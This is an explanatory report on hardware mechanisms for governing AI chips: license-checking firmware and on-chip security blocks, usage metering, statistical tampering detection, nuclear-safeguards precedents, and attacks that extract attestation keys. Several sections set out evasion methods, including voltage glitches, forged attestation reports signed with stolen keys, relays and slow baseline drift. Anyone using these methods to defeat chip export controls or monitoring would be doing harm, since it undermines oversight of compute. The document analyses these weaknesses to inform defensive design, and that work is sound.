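CNAS and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, both proposed "offline licensing" in January 2024, in which the chip checks the license itself without contacting the issuer. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) works out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

Each license is a small file containing a chip's device ID, a license number, an allowance of clock cycles and the regulator's signature. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days. The chip handles licenses as follows:

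1. Verified boot and rollback protection keep out altered firmware and older versions that have no license check.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's memory for a license. The device ID must match the chip's own, the license number must be higher than any the chip has used before, and the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example). The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
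3. If no license passes, the chip asks for one and does no computation.
4. If one passes, the chip permanently records its number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

These licenses grant an allowance of clock cycles and have no expiry date. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track the time a chip has been in use. A chip probably also has several clocks, so it could compare them to detect tampering.

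The design requires verified boot, rollback protection and memory that an attacker can't easily rewrite. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes the first two, and Petrie infers the third because rollback protection depends on it. It is unclear how much of that memory is free, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each license used one bit, five years of 30-day licenses would need about 61 bits, and daily licenses would need 1,825. Restarts would use more bits, because the unused part of a license is lost when the chip loses power. A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a random number at each start and wait for a signed reply.

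Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Progress has been slower. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that such mechanisms do not exist on current hardware, and that nobody can add them to chips that don't already have certain firmware.

Petrie also lists ways to defeat the design. An operator could stockpile licenses and keep computing after the regulator stopped issuing them, so the regulator should ask for signed evidence that the chip has used its old licenses before sending more. Attackers might tamper with the wires that feed the meter, or disable whatever halts the chip. Physical attacks are the main weakness. A single well-timed voltage glitch might make the firmware accept a forged license, and the chip would then run until the forged allowance ran out. Petrie responds mainly that such attacks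 would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

The original buyer of a smuggled chip could also keep renewing its license, because the license identifies the chip but not its location. The buyer could then email each new license to wherever the chip is now. Petrie acknowledges that smugglers could file false applications, and suggests that regulators stop issuing licenses for any chips that a random inspection finds missing. To catch diversion sooner, the issuer would need evidence of the chip's location at each renewal.

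### Thousands of license checks on one chip

In the firmware design, one decision by one piece of code unlocks the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, removes this single point of failure by building thousands of small "security blocks" into the silicon. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data, and checks licenses independently:

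1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a random nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

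If only some blocks are unlocked, the chip gives faulty results, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. If an attacker could glitch any one block with 99% reliability and the attempts were independent, the chance of succeeding on 1,000 blocks at once would be about 0.004%. But the blocks share a power supply, so one glitch might affect many of them. Petrie suggests that the blocks run their checks at random times to prevent this. A design flaw would also be the same in every copy of a block, so he recommends mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography or none.

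Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. In the main design, the blocks store the issuer's public key but no secrets, so a laboratory that opened the chip would find nothing it could use to sign licenses.

Anyone who stole the issuer's private key could unlock every block on every chip that relies on it. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could replace the matching public key with an update, but here that key is wired into the circuit. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign each license.

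The random nonces don't identify the chip either, so an owner could submit a smuggled chip's nonces as though they came from a registered one. The chip could sign them with its attestation key, but then the issuer would again rely on a secret stored in the chip.

Other drawbacks are practical. Manufacturers would have to design the blocks into a new generation of chips and wait years for those chips to replace older ones. A faulty block could stop a legitimate user's chip. Each renewal also sends roughly 10 kilobytes of random-looking data out of the chip, which could worry operators of isolated data centers because stolen data could look the same. Ansari adds that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A state that could edit circuits might unlock a few chips, but the design is mainly meant to stop a well-funded group from unlocking 10,000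 or more.

### Counting what a chip has done

A renewal request can also carry a usage report. O'Gara and colleagues, adapting RAND's work, list quantities that a chip could count:

| Quantity | What it mostly reflects |
|---|---|
| Floating-point operations | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Integer operations | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Traffic to and from memory | Movement of model weights, intermediate results and data |
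| Traffic between chips | Training or running a model on several chips |
| Traffic between chip and host | Loading data, saving copies of the model, distributed training |
| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the chip is used overall |

The H100 already has counters for many of these, according to Ansari, but Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. He considers them the weakest option against a hostile operator, although they might suit domestic regulation of cooperative companies. Stronger designs would put the meter in the security blocks or in a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Nobody had built a working prototype of an on-chip meter for governance when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026.

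To make the count useful to an issuer, the chip would include it in a signed request. The request contains the chip's identity *i*, the number *L* of its last license, the total *U* it has counted since manufacture, and the issuer's nonce *n*, along with a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, (*i*, *L*, *U*, *n*)). The issuer subtracts the previous total from *U* and compares the difference with the allowance it granted. A lifetime total is better than a monthly one because work hidden from one report would have to stay hidden from all later ones.

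Some discrepancies would be more suspicious than others:

- **Use exceeds the licenses issued.** A working license check makes this impossible, so either the check or the meter has failed.
- **The total goes down.** As with a boot count, a fall would be hard to explain innocently.
- **The allowance runs out too soon.** At 1.7 billion cycles a second, 30 days is about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip that used them in 20 days would have run 50% faster than that, or miscounted.
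- **Energy use is high but the operation count is low.** The chip may be doing work that the meter misses, although some legitimate programs spend most of their time moving data.
- **Renewals continue while the total barely rises.** The operator may be stockpiling licenses, or may just have too little work for the chip.

Energy is a useful cross-check because power readings are difficult to falsify without physical modifications, as Petrie and Aarne note. A verifier that trusted neither the host nor the chip could also give the chip a task and observe how it performs. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores timing and memory measurements that correlate with real computing activity, and presents them as a complement to future accountability mechanisms.

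Signed totals could also help check what a developer says about its training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of verifying reported figures. If 10,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 days, their signed totals would add up to about 10²⁵ operations. A developer that had declared half that number would have to account for the rest. It might have a good explanation, since the total doesn't show whether the chips trained one large model or many small ones.

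### A 30-day license in four cases

Suppose a license expires 30 days after issue, and the chip has a clock that the operator can't alter. The host normally requests a renewal on day 25. If no renewal arrives by day 30, the chip keeps working for a seven-day grace period and stops on day 37.

In a normal renewal, the host sends the chip's signed measurement and usage total on day 25. Both look right, so the issuer sends a new license.

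**Outage.** The site loses its network connection from day 24 to day 34. The license expires on day 30, but the grace period keeps the chip running until it renews the license on day 34. The usage total in the renewal request covers the whole outage. If the outage had lasted longer, the operator could have brought in a license on a storage device.

**Retirement.** The operator permanently shuts the chip down on day 20 and doesn't tell the issuer. No request arrives, and the chip does no more work.

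**Bypass.** The operator loads altered firmware that ignores expiry. It sends no request, because the chip's measurement would fail, and the chip keeps computing.

| Case | What the issuer has received by day 32 | By day 40 | Computing on day 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal renewal | Request on day 25 | Nothing more due yet | Yes, with a license |
| Outage | Nothing | Request on day 34 | Yes, with a license |
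| Retirement | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Bypass | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, without a license |

On day 32, the issuer can't distinguish the last three cases. By day 40, it can identify the outage, but the retired chip and the bypassed chip still look the same, even though only the bypassed one is still computing. The license narrows the possibilities. Without it, a silent chip might be working normally behind a broken connection, but once the license's grace period ends, a silent chip is either idle or running without permission.

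To tell retired chips from bypassed ones, the issuer needs evidence from outside the chip. It could require operators to return retired chips as well as dead ones, or check the site's electricity use. An operator that claims to have retired 500 chips of 1,200 watts each should be using up to 600 kilowatts less, unless it has replaced them. But the site's power use would also fall if the operator had moved the chips elsewhere. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that the authorities would be alerted if a large number of chips stopped reporting, but a few bypassed chips could pass for ordinary retirements.

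The operator in the fourth case stops requesting licenses only because the issuer requires a measurement with each request. If the operator had bypassed the license check without changing the firmware, for example by editing a circuit, it could keep renewing a license it didn't need in order to look like the first case.

A longer grace period protects honest operators from outages but also gives thieves more time. A chip stolen just after renewal would run for up to 37 days in this example. Petrie recommends licenses that last long enough, perhaps days, for an operator to restore communication by other means.

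### Stopping the chip or raising an alarm

An issuer could instead leave an unlicensed chip running and only raise an alarm. For a chip that has gone silent, the alarm adds little to an ordinary missed check-in. A license that stops the chip also gives better evidence of tampering. If inspectors find an unlicensed chip still computing after its grace period, someone must have defeated the check or forged a license. If the license only raises an alarm, the operator may have forgotten to renew it.

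The disadvantage of stopping chips is that wrongly refusing to renew a license does harm. A fleet of 100,000 chips on 30-day licenses needs about 1.2 million renewals a year. If the issuer mistakenly refused one in 10,000, it would stop about 120 chips a year, and one stopped chip can hold up a training job that runs on thousands. A fault in the issuer's system could be much worse, because every chip that depends on the issuer would stop when its license ran out.

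Someone might also cause such a failure deliberately. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the issuer's signing key would permanently disable the chips that need it, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. A government that controlled the key could refuse renewals to pressure another country. Nvidia objects to built-in disabling features partly because attackers could misuse them. In 2025 it called them a "gift to hackers and hostile actors," Tom's Hardware reported.

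Slowing the chip down is a compromise. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system. A hospital whose chips dropped to a tenth of their speed could keep its most urgent services running while it sorted out a licensing error. But a smuggler with 10,000 chips running at that speed would still have the computing power of 1,000 chips at full speed.

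The right choice probably depends on where the chips are. For a domestic cloud company that regulators can fine or inspect, an alarm followed by throttling seems sufficient. For exports to places where the issuer has no legal power, an alarm may have no effect, so the case for stopping the chip is stronger.

### Foster's plan for a licensing law

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a bill the following year requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* gives the timing as early in the year. The bill would go further than the Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors. Infobae notes that the act would help locate diverted chips but not disable them.

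In an earlier talk, Foster said a chip would check its license each time it started, using a trusted timer that he says Nvidia's GPU modules already contain, and the owner would renew the license every six months. As he described it, the chip could run past the expiry date until someone restarted it, because it checks only at startup. Petrie's 2024 design avoids this by checking the meter while the chip runs. Six months is also a long time for a stolen chip to keep working.

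Owners would have to report how they used their chips, and the issuer could raise any failure to report when the license came up for renewal. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster also argues that the United States should not control the licenses alone. He suggests splitting the signing key among, for example, six countries, so that any four could issue a license. A thief would then need to steal four shares of the key, but any three countries could block every renewal by withholding theirs.

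He also acknowledges that the scheme requires verified boot that nobody can bypass, and he found Nvidia's public documents inconsistent about whether a debug mode can bypass it. He said that exported chips could not be allowed to have such a mode.

Accounts of the 2027 proposal differ on what a chip would need a license to do. Bot Mutiny reports that a chip would need a valid license to connect, while Ynet describes the license as a condition for activating the chip. If the law required a license only for connecting to a network, an operator could keep using an unlicensed chip offline.

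## Deciding when a signal becomes an alarm

Lapsed licenses, missed check-ins, odd temperatures and wrong measurements can all have innocent causes. A verifier watching 100,000 chips will see some of these signals every day and can't send an inspector each time. It needs to estimate the probability of tampering from all of a chip's signals, and decide how high that probability must be to justify each response.

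### Combining signals from one chip

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, is simplest with odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × *P*(signal | tampered) / *P*(signal | healthy)

The fraction at the end, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times as often the signal appears in tampered chips as in healthy ones.

Suppose someone has tampered with 1 chip in 10,000, and an unusual power reading appears in 90% of tampered chips and 1% of healthy ones. The odds of tampering start at 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.01 = 90, so a chip with the unusual reading has odds of 90 to 9,999, or about a 0.9% probability of tampering. In a fleet of 100,000, the reading would appear in nine of the ten tampered chips and about 1,000 healthy ones.

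A second, independent signal with the same rates multiplies the odds by 90 again. They become 8,100 to 9,999, a probability of about 45%. If the verifier looks for the second signal and doesn't find it, the odds after the first signal instead shrink by a factor of about ten (0.1/0.99), to a probability of about 0.09%.

A signal's rate among healthy chips often matters more than its rate among tampered ones. Suppose 10% of tampered chips ever report firmware that matches no manifest, but only one healthy chip in a million does. The likelihood ratio is 100,000, so this signal alone would raise the probability of tampering from about 0.01% to about 91%.

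The probability of tampering also depends on the starting odds. If the verifier had reason to think that a particular buyer had altered 1 chip in 100, a single unusual power reading from one of that buyer's chips would mean about a 48% chance that the chip had been altered.

### Signals with the same innocent cause

The 45% figure is based on the assumption that a healthy chip with one signal is no more likely than other healthy chips to show the second. This is often false. A failing fan, for example, can make a chip both run hot and slow down. The table shows how the result changes when the assumption is false and the other numbers stay the same.

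| Healthy chips with the first signal that also show the second | Probability of tampering after both |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 45% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 0.8% |

In the last row, the second signal is useless as evidence of tampering. It slightly lowers the probability of tampering, because 10% of tampered chips would not have shown it.

The digital cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leaves in nuclear plants have had faults that could be mistaken for tampering. *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, describes cameras that began to show wrong dates and lose their settings after the agency approved them in July 1998. Someone hiding a theft might want to cause either fault. The designer blamed a timing circuit and released new firmware, but upgraded cameras failed in the same way between March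 and June 2000. That August, a German laboratory bombarded a camera with neutrons and reproduced all the symptoms. Stray radiation was probably causing both faults by corrupting the electronics.

Field tests before approval had found only one failure in 170 camera-months, and the specifications hadn't mentioned radiation. A false-alarm rate from a manufacturer's laboratory could be a similarly poor guide to the rate in data centers. A verifier would do better to count how often signals occur together among chips in use. If two signals each appear in 1% of 100,000 healthy chips and are independent, about ten chips should show both. If 400 do, the signals probably share a cause.

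### The unknown behavior of tampered chips

Fleet records can supply the 1% figure, because nearly all the chips in a fleet are presumably healthy. The 90% figure would have to come from experiments on tampered accelerators, and such experiments are lacking. A verifier could pay a laboratory to alter a few hundred chips and record the results, but the results would cover only the tampering methods the laboratory thought to try.

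A competent operator will also try to suppress the signals, which is easy with unsigned telemetry. If only 2% of tampered chips then show the unusual power reading, the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 2. An unusual reading raises the probability of tampering from 0.01% to only 0.02%, and the verifier learns almost nothing from a normal one.

These probabilities are therefore estimates, not measured facts about a chip, and are more useful for ranking chips for investigation than for accusing anyone.

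### Detecting slow drift

Some changes are too small to stand out on any one day but add up over weeks. The cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control, keeps a running total of the evidence:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + log-likelihood ratio of today's reading)

The log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it is positive when the reading fits tampering better and negative when it fits a healthy chip better. The running total of these values never falls below zero, because otherwise a chip with years of normal readings would build up a large negative total, which would delay any later alarm.

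Suppose the verifier measures how far a chip's temperature is from its usual value, in standard deviations (a measure of normal day-to-day variation). Healthy readings follow a bell curve centered on 0, and the verifier assumes that tampering moves the center to 1. For a reading *x*, the log-likelihood ratio is then *x* − 0.5. The alarm threshold is 5, and someone alters the chip just before day 4.

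| Day | Reading | Log-likelihood ratio | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.3 (alarm) |

No reading reaches two standard deviations, so a rule that looked only for extreme days would have missed the change.

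By a standard approximation, a healthy chip causes a false alarm about once every 940 days at this threshold, so a fleet of 100,000 healthy chips causes more than 100 a day. Raising the threshold to 10 cuts this to fewer than one a day but doubles the average time to detect the change, from about 10 days to about 20.

The test works only if tampering resembles what the verifier assumed. If the real change is less than half a standard deviation, the total tends to fall back to zero and the alarm may take months. If tampering lowers the temperature, this test can't detect it. A second running total could track falls in temperature, but it would cause more false alarms.

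An adversary could also exploit how a verifier defines "usual". Fans collect dust and chips age, so a verifier may want to update each chip's baseline temperature. Suppose it moves the baseline 5% of the way toward each day's reading and raises an alarm when a reading is 3°C above the baseline. If an operator raises the temperature by 0.1°C a day, the readings will never be more than 2°C above the baseline (0.1/0.05), so after 100 days the chip can run 10°C hotter without an alarm. The verifier could catch this by also comparing readings with the original baseline, although ordinary aging would then cause some false alarms.

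### Comparing chips across a fleet

Comparing a chip with its neighbors can help separate the effects of aging and weather from tampering. If one chip is 8°C hotter than last month and so are the other chips in its rack, the cooling is probably at fault. The verifier can subtract the group's median from each reading and test the difference. The chips need to be similar in model, age, cooling and workload, because an idle chip will look odd among busy ones.

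Comparison within a group fails if the operator alters the whole group, so the verifier should also compare sites. At the earlier rates, a healthy site with 5,000 chips should have about 50 with the unusual power reading, usually between 36 and 64. If the operator altered 100 chips, the number would rise to about 139. The verifier would then have strong evidence of a problem at the site, even though it couldn't be sure about any one chip. But a bad batch of power supplies could produce the same excess. The comparison would also miss an operator who altered a single chip, because the expected count would rise only from 50 to about 51.

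### From a signal to a physical check

A verifier can start with cheap checks and move to expensive ones only if the suspicion remains:

1. Repeat the challenge with a new nonce. This deals with lost messages and brief faults within minutes.
2. Demand a fresh attestation. The operator restarts the chip, which then sends a full signed report. A wrong measurement here would greatly increase suspicion, but a correct one cannot clear a chip whose key someone may have copied.
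3. Ask the operator for an explanation, and compare it with maintenance notices and boot counts.
4. Compare neighboring chips, to see whether they share the signal and whether the explanation should have affected them too.
5. Request a physical check of the chip and its server.

The verifier can do the fourth step without the operator's help, so it might sometimes do that step before asking for an explanation, because asking warns the operator. Each step also needs a deadline, or an operator could answer questions for weeks while removing the evidence.

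Costs can help set the threshold for the last step. If a physical check costs $5,000 and the verifier would pay $500,000 to avoid missing a tampered chip, a check is worthwhile when the probability of tampering exceeds 1%. In the earlier example, a chip with one signal is just below this threshold, at 0.9%, and a chip with two independent signals is far above it. These dollar amounts are invented, and a government worried about one stolen key might use a much lower threshold.

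### Cameras and seals in nuclear plants

The closest precedent is the IAEA's remote monitoring of nuclear material. By 2016 the agency was using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to its *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*. The cameras sit in tamper-indicating cases with long-lasting batteries, and cryptography protects their pictures. Some seals are electronic and send pulses of light around a loop of optical fiber, recording the time and duration of every opening. An operator may open such a seal for legitimate work, and inspectors later compare the record with what the operator declared.

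Many of these devices also send state-of-health messages, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as data on whether equipment is working, including signs of malfunction or tampering. Regular messages let the agency find a problem early enough to fix it. Authentication measures are meant to show that data are genuine and come from a particular device. If someone compromises a component that the device's security depends on, the agency can no longer use that device's data to draw independent conclusions.

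*Four Years of Experience on State of Health (SoH) Remote Data Transmission* (Moreira, Bonino and colleagues, 2021) describes monitoring equipment at one reactor in Brazil and one in Argentina. The equipment reports twice a day to ABACC, the two countries' joint nuclear inspection agency, which shares the data with the IAEA. ABACC's software compares readings such as voltage and current with fixed limits. In December 2017, a camera triggered an alarm by drawing 202 milliamps, above the limit of 200.

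Later software sorts events into warnings and critical events. A power cut to a camera is only a warning, because the camera can run on its battery. In May 2019, repeated critical errors from a device that counts spent fuel led technicians to visit the plant and replace a module. In another case, equipment reported critical communication errors for most of March, but technicians downgraded them because they recognized the cause, a faulty USB driver, and no data had been lost. Downgrading them was sensible, though an attacker who knew about the fault might be able to pass off tampering as the same fault.

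The system sends no pictures, and officials from both countries can use a dedicated computer to check everything it transmits. A chip verifier could copy this arrangement to reassure operators that reports contain no models or customer data.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports availability above 99.9% for its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended monitoring systems between July 2024 and June 2025, and attributes this to backup components and preventive maintenance. The agency calculates availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to the number of times it used a system, so the figure doesn't show how often data arrived on time.

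Connections have been much less dependable in wartime. The IAEA lost its data link to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhya plant twice in 2022, first for nearly two weeks and then for about a week. At Chornobyl, the link was down for two months, and the IAEA's *Update 75* (2022) reports that new satellite channels and other technical work restored it.

The devices keep their own records, so these gaps did not necessarily mean lost evidence. The Ukrainian operator said it had stored the data from the first Zaporizhzhya outage and sent them when the link returned, according to Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022). Bellona's *Germany wants independence from Russian nuclear fuel, using Rosatom as a bridge* reported that inspectors still planned to review the pictures from that period. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that remote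 data could not replace inspectors on site.

### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

An IAEA camera is separate from the uranium it monitors. If the camera breaks, the uranium is probably still there, and another camera or a seal may cover the gap. An accelerator reports on itself, so the same attack can alter both the chip and its reports. The IAEA also tests its equipment for security weaknesses before approving it, whereas an accelerator is a commercial product that belongs to the operator.

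Unlike the cameras, current accelerators keep no authenticated record of what happens during an outage.

Chip monitoring would also involve far more devices. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability for its statistical tests of nuclear material accounts at a small value, such as 1%. A 1% rate in daily tests of 100,000 chips would mean 1,000 false alarms a day.

Physical checks are less conclusive for chips than for nuclear material. The IAEA doesn't treat an anomaly from a camera or seal as proof that material is missing, and ultimately finds out by verifying the material itself. An inspector can confirm that an accelerator is present and look for damage to its package, but finding an altered circuit may mean destroying the chip, and even that might not show whether someone has copied its key.

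The IAEA also has legal rights of access. If a state's explanations are inadequate, the agency can conduct a special inspection after consulting the state. In practice, though, these rights depend on the state's cooperation. The IAEA (2026) reported that it had pressed Iran to restart safeguards activities after military attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, and insisted that Iran could not suspend its obligations. A chip manufacturer whose only authority comes from a sales contract would have even less power to make an operator admit inspectors.

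## What a verifier sees after a key is stolen

Anyone with a copy of a chip's attestation key can sign any measurement, boot count or sensor reading, and the signature will be as valid as the chip's own.

Suppose a chip's approved firmware has the hash a41c. An operator copies the chip's key, then alters the firmware, which changes its hash to e7f2. When the verifier sends a nonce, a program on an ordinary computer uses the copied key to sign the nonce together with a41c. The report passes because the certificate is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the measurement matches the reference value. The program can keep answering scheduled check-ins this way for years, wherever the altered chip is running.

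### Four failures with different consequences

A stolen device key lets the thief forge reports from one chip. On Hopper, the damage depends on whether the thief has the attestation key or the device identity key that certifies it. If the chip derives its attestation key partly from firmware measurements, as Gu and colleagues believe, a firmware update would give the chip a new attestation key. The thief could not use the old key to claim that the chip runs the new firmware, because the verifier checks that the certificate and the report give the same firmware identifier. But a thief with the device identity key could certify new attestation keys after every update.

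A manufacturer also has keys that it uses to certify other keys, such as the provisioner key that signs Nvidia's device certificates. Someone who stole that key could certify chips that never existed, or attach a new key to a real chip's identity. A verifier could catch both kinds of forgery if it had its own list of every chip sold and each chip's public key. No theft of such a key from Nvidia is publicly known.

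In a relay, the operator passes along a true report from a healthy chip somewhere else, without stealing a key. If the verifier asks for a particular chip, a relay works only when that chip is healthy and in the wrong place. If the verifier accepts any genuine chip, a healthy one can report in place of an altered one. But if the verifier accepts each identity only once, an operator with 1,000 altered chips would still need 1,000 healthy ones.

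Host software can invent telemetry without a key or a second chip, but the signed measurements remain accurate.

| Failure | What the verifier still sees correctly | What may be false |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen device key | Someone with that chip's key answered a fresh challenge | Everything in the signed report, and all telemetry |
| Stolen vouching key | The certificates lead back to the manufacturer | Whether the chip exists, who holds its key and everything in its reports |
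| Relay to a healthy chip | The identity and firmware of the chip that answered | Which machine that chip is in, and the condition of the machine under test |
| Invented telemetry | The identity and firmware in the signed report | Power, temperature, errors and host details |

### WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC published two attacks that let an operator cheaply steal a key from a server's main processor. Each attack uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and the server and records the traffic between them.

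The targets were trusted execution environments. Intel's SGX isolates part of a program, and its TDX isolates a whole virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP is similar to TDX.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Processors affected | Intel's third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD's Zen 5 server chips, with DDR5 memory |
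| Protections broken | SGX | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Keys taken | An SGX attestation key | An Intel key that vouches for attestation keys; on AMD, signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine |

The Intel generations come from *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel's announcement responding to the second attack. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the first attack used second-hand electronics. According to The Hacker News (2025), researchers at other universities developed a third attack in the same period, Battering RAM, which needed less than $50 of equipment.

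In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took the Intel key from a machine with "UpToDate" status, Intel's label for a fully patched platform. This key certifies the attestation key that signs a TDX report (*EnclaveX*, 2026). They used it to certify their own attestation keys and could then sign any SGX or TDX report on any processor. The stolen key was meant to certify only one machine's attestation keys, so stealing it was much less serious than stealing Intel's root key would be.

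*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes a forged report that received the highest trust level from Intel's standard check even though its measurements were nonsense. A verifier that compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected the report, but the forgers could have signed the correct values just as easily.

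According to the review, WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, gives three minutes for TEE.fail, perhaps because he counts only part of the work. Neither attack requires opening the chip's package, unlike the physical attacks that Ibrahim and colleagues assumed would take hours or weeks. Even 15 minutes is short enough to make missed check-ins a less reliable defense. A server offline for that long could be installing an update, and with daily check-ins the verifier would probably not notice the outage.

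The same technique would be harder to use on an H100 because its main memory is inside the package. The host processor's memory is outside its package, so the signed evidence about the host is probably easier to forge than the evidence about the GPU.

### The borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's confidential computing check while running programs without any protection, using a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. They did not extract the GPU's attestation key or alter its report. Nvidia's reports did not identify the virtual machine that the GPU was serving, so a relying party could not tell that the report came from another system.

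Evidence about the host, forged with the stolen Intel key, made the whole system look trustworthy. The team demonstrated this on a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, both built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. Users of either would have believed that a GPU was protecting their data, but the researchers write on their website, which Goodin quotes, that they "don't even own a GPU to begin with".

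SecurityWeek accurately reported that attackers could use extracted attestation keys to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing. The keys came from the Intel processor, though a reader might assume they were Nvidia's.

Nobody seems to have published an attack that extracts an Nvidia GPU's attestation key. The closest recent result is *GPUBreach* (2026), which gained access to a workstation GPU's memory and recovered encryption keys belonging to another user's program. It succeeded in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Those keys were ordinary application data that stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond, whereas Nvidia burns the device identity key into fuses.

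Keys stored in fuses are not necessarily safe either. In August 2024, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, said he had extracted two root keys from an Intel processor, including the one that supports remote attestation. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* discusses his claim. Because the claim concerns an Intel processor, it is only weak evidence of how hard extraction would be on an accelerator. The lack of a publicly known extraction from an accelerator doesn't rule out that a state has managed one.

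### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. Intel said its memory encryption offers only limited protection against someone with physical access, so it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, along with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs, and promised more details once the researchers published.

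Physical controls don't help a verifier who suspects the company that runs them. Goodin reports that even the physical security at large cloud providers might not stop a government from ordering a company to attack its own machines.

A software update can't remove the weakness. When a server processor encrypts the same data at the same memory location, it produces the same result every time. This helps it protect very large memories quickly, but it also lets an observer recognize repeated data. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the encryption hardware with microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would make servers significantly more expensive to own. Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

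### One stolen key in a fleet of 10,000 chips

How far a theft spreads depends on how many chips rely on the stolen key.

| Stolen key | Chips whose reports the thief can forge | Chips that revoking the key cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's own key | 1 | 1 |
| Key shared by the eight chips in a server | 8 | 8 |
| Key shared by a batch of 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Key shared by the whole fleet | 10,000 | 10,000 |
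| Manufacturer's key that vouches for the fleet | 10,000, plus any number of invented chips | 10,000 |

A verifier with its own list of genuine public keys could go on accepting the real chips after the manufacturer revoked the vouching key.

Sharing a key also gives a thief more places to steal it from. Suppose each of 10,000 chips has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of having its key stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 63%. If the chips all share one key, a single theft lets the thief forge every chip's reports, whereas with separate keys the thief could forge the reports of only one more chip a year on average.

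Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this problem on Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data confidential. All the computers that validate its transactions share one master key. The team extracted a key from one node and used it to obtain the master key, which breaks confidentiality for the whole network. For ethical reasons, they attacked a separate copy of the system.

Separate keys make large-scale cheating slow as long as each theft is slow. If one theft takes a laboratory ten hours, stealing 10,000 keys takes 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years of continuous work. If someone found an attack on GPUs as quick as the 15-minute one on Intel's processors, the same laboratory could finish in 104 days.

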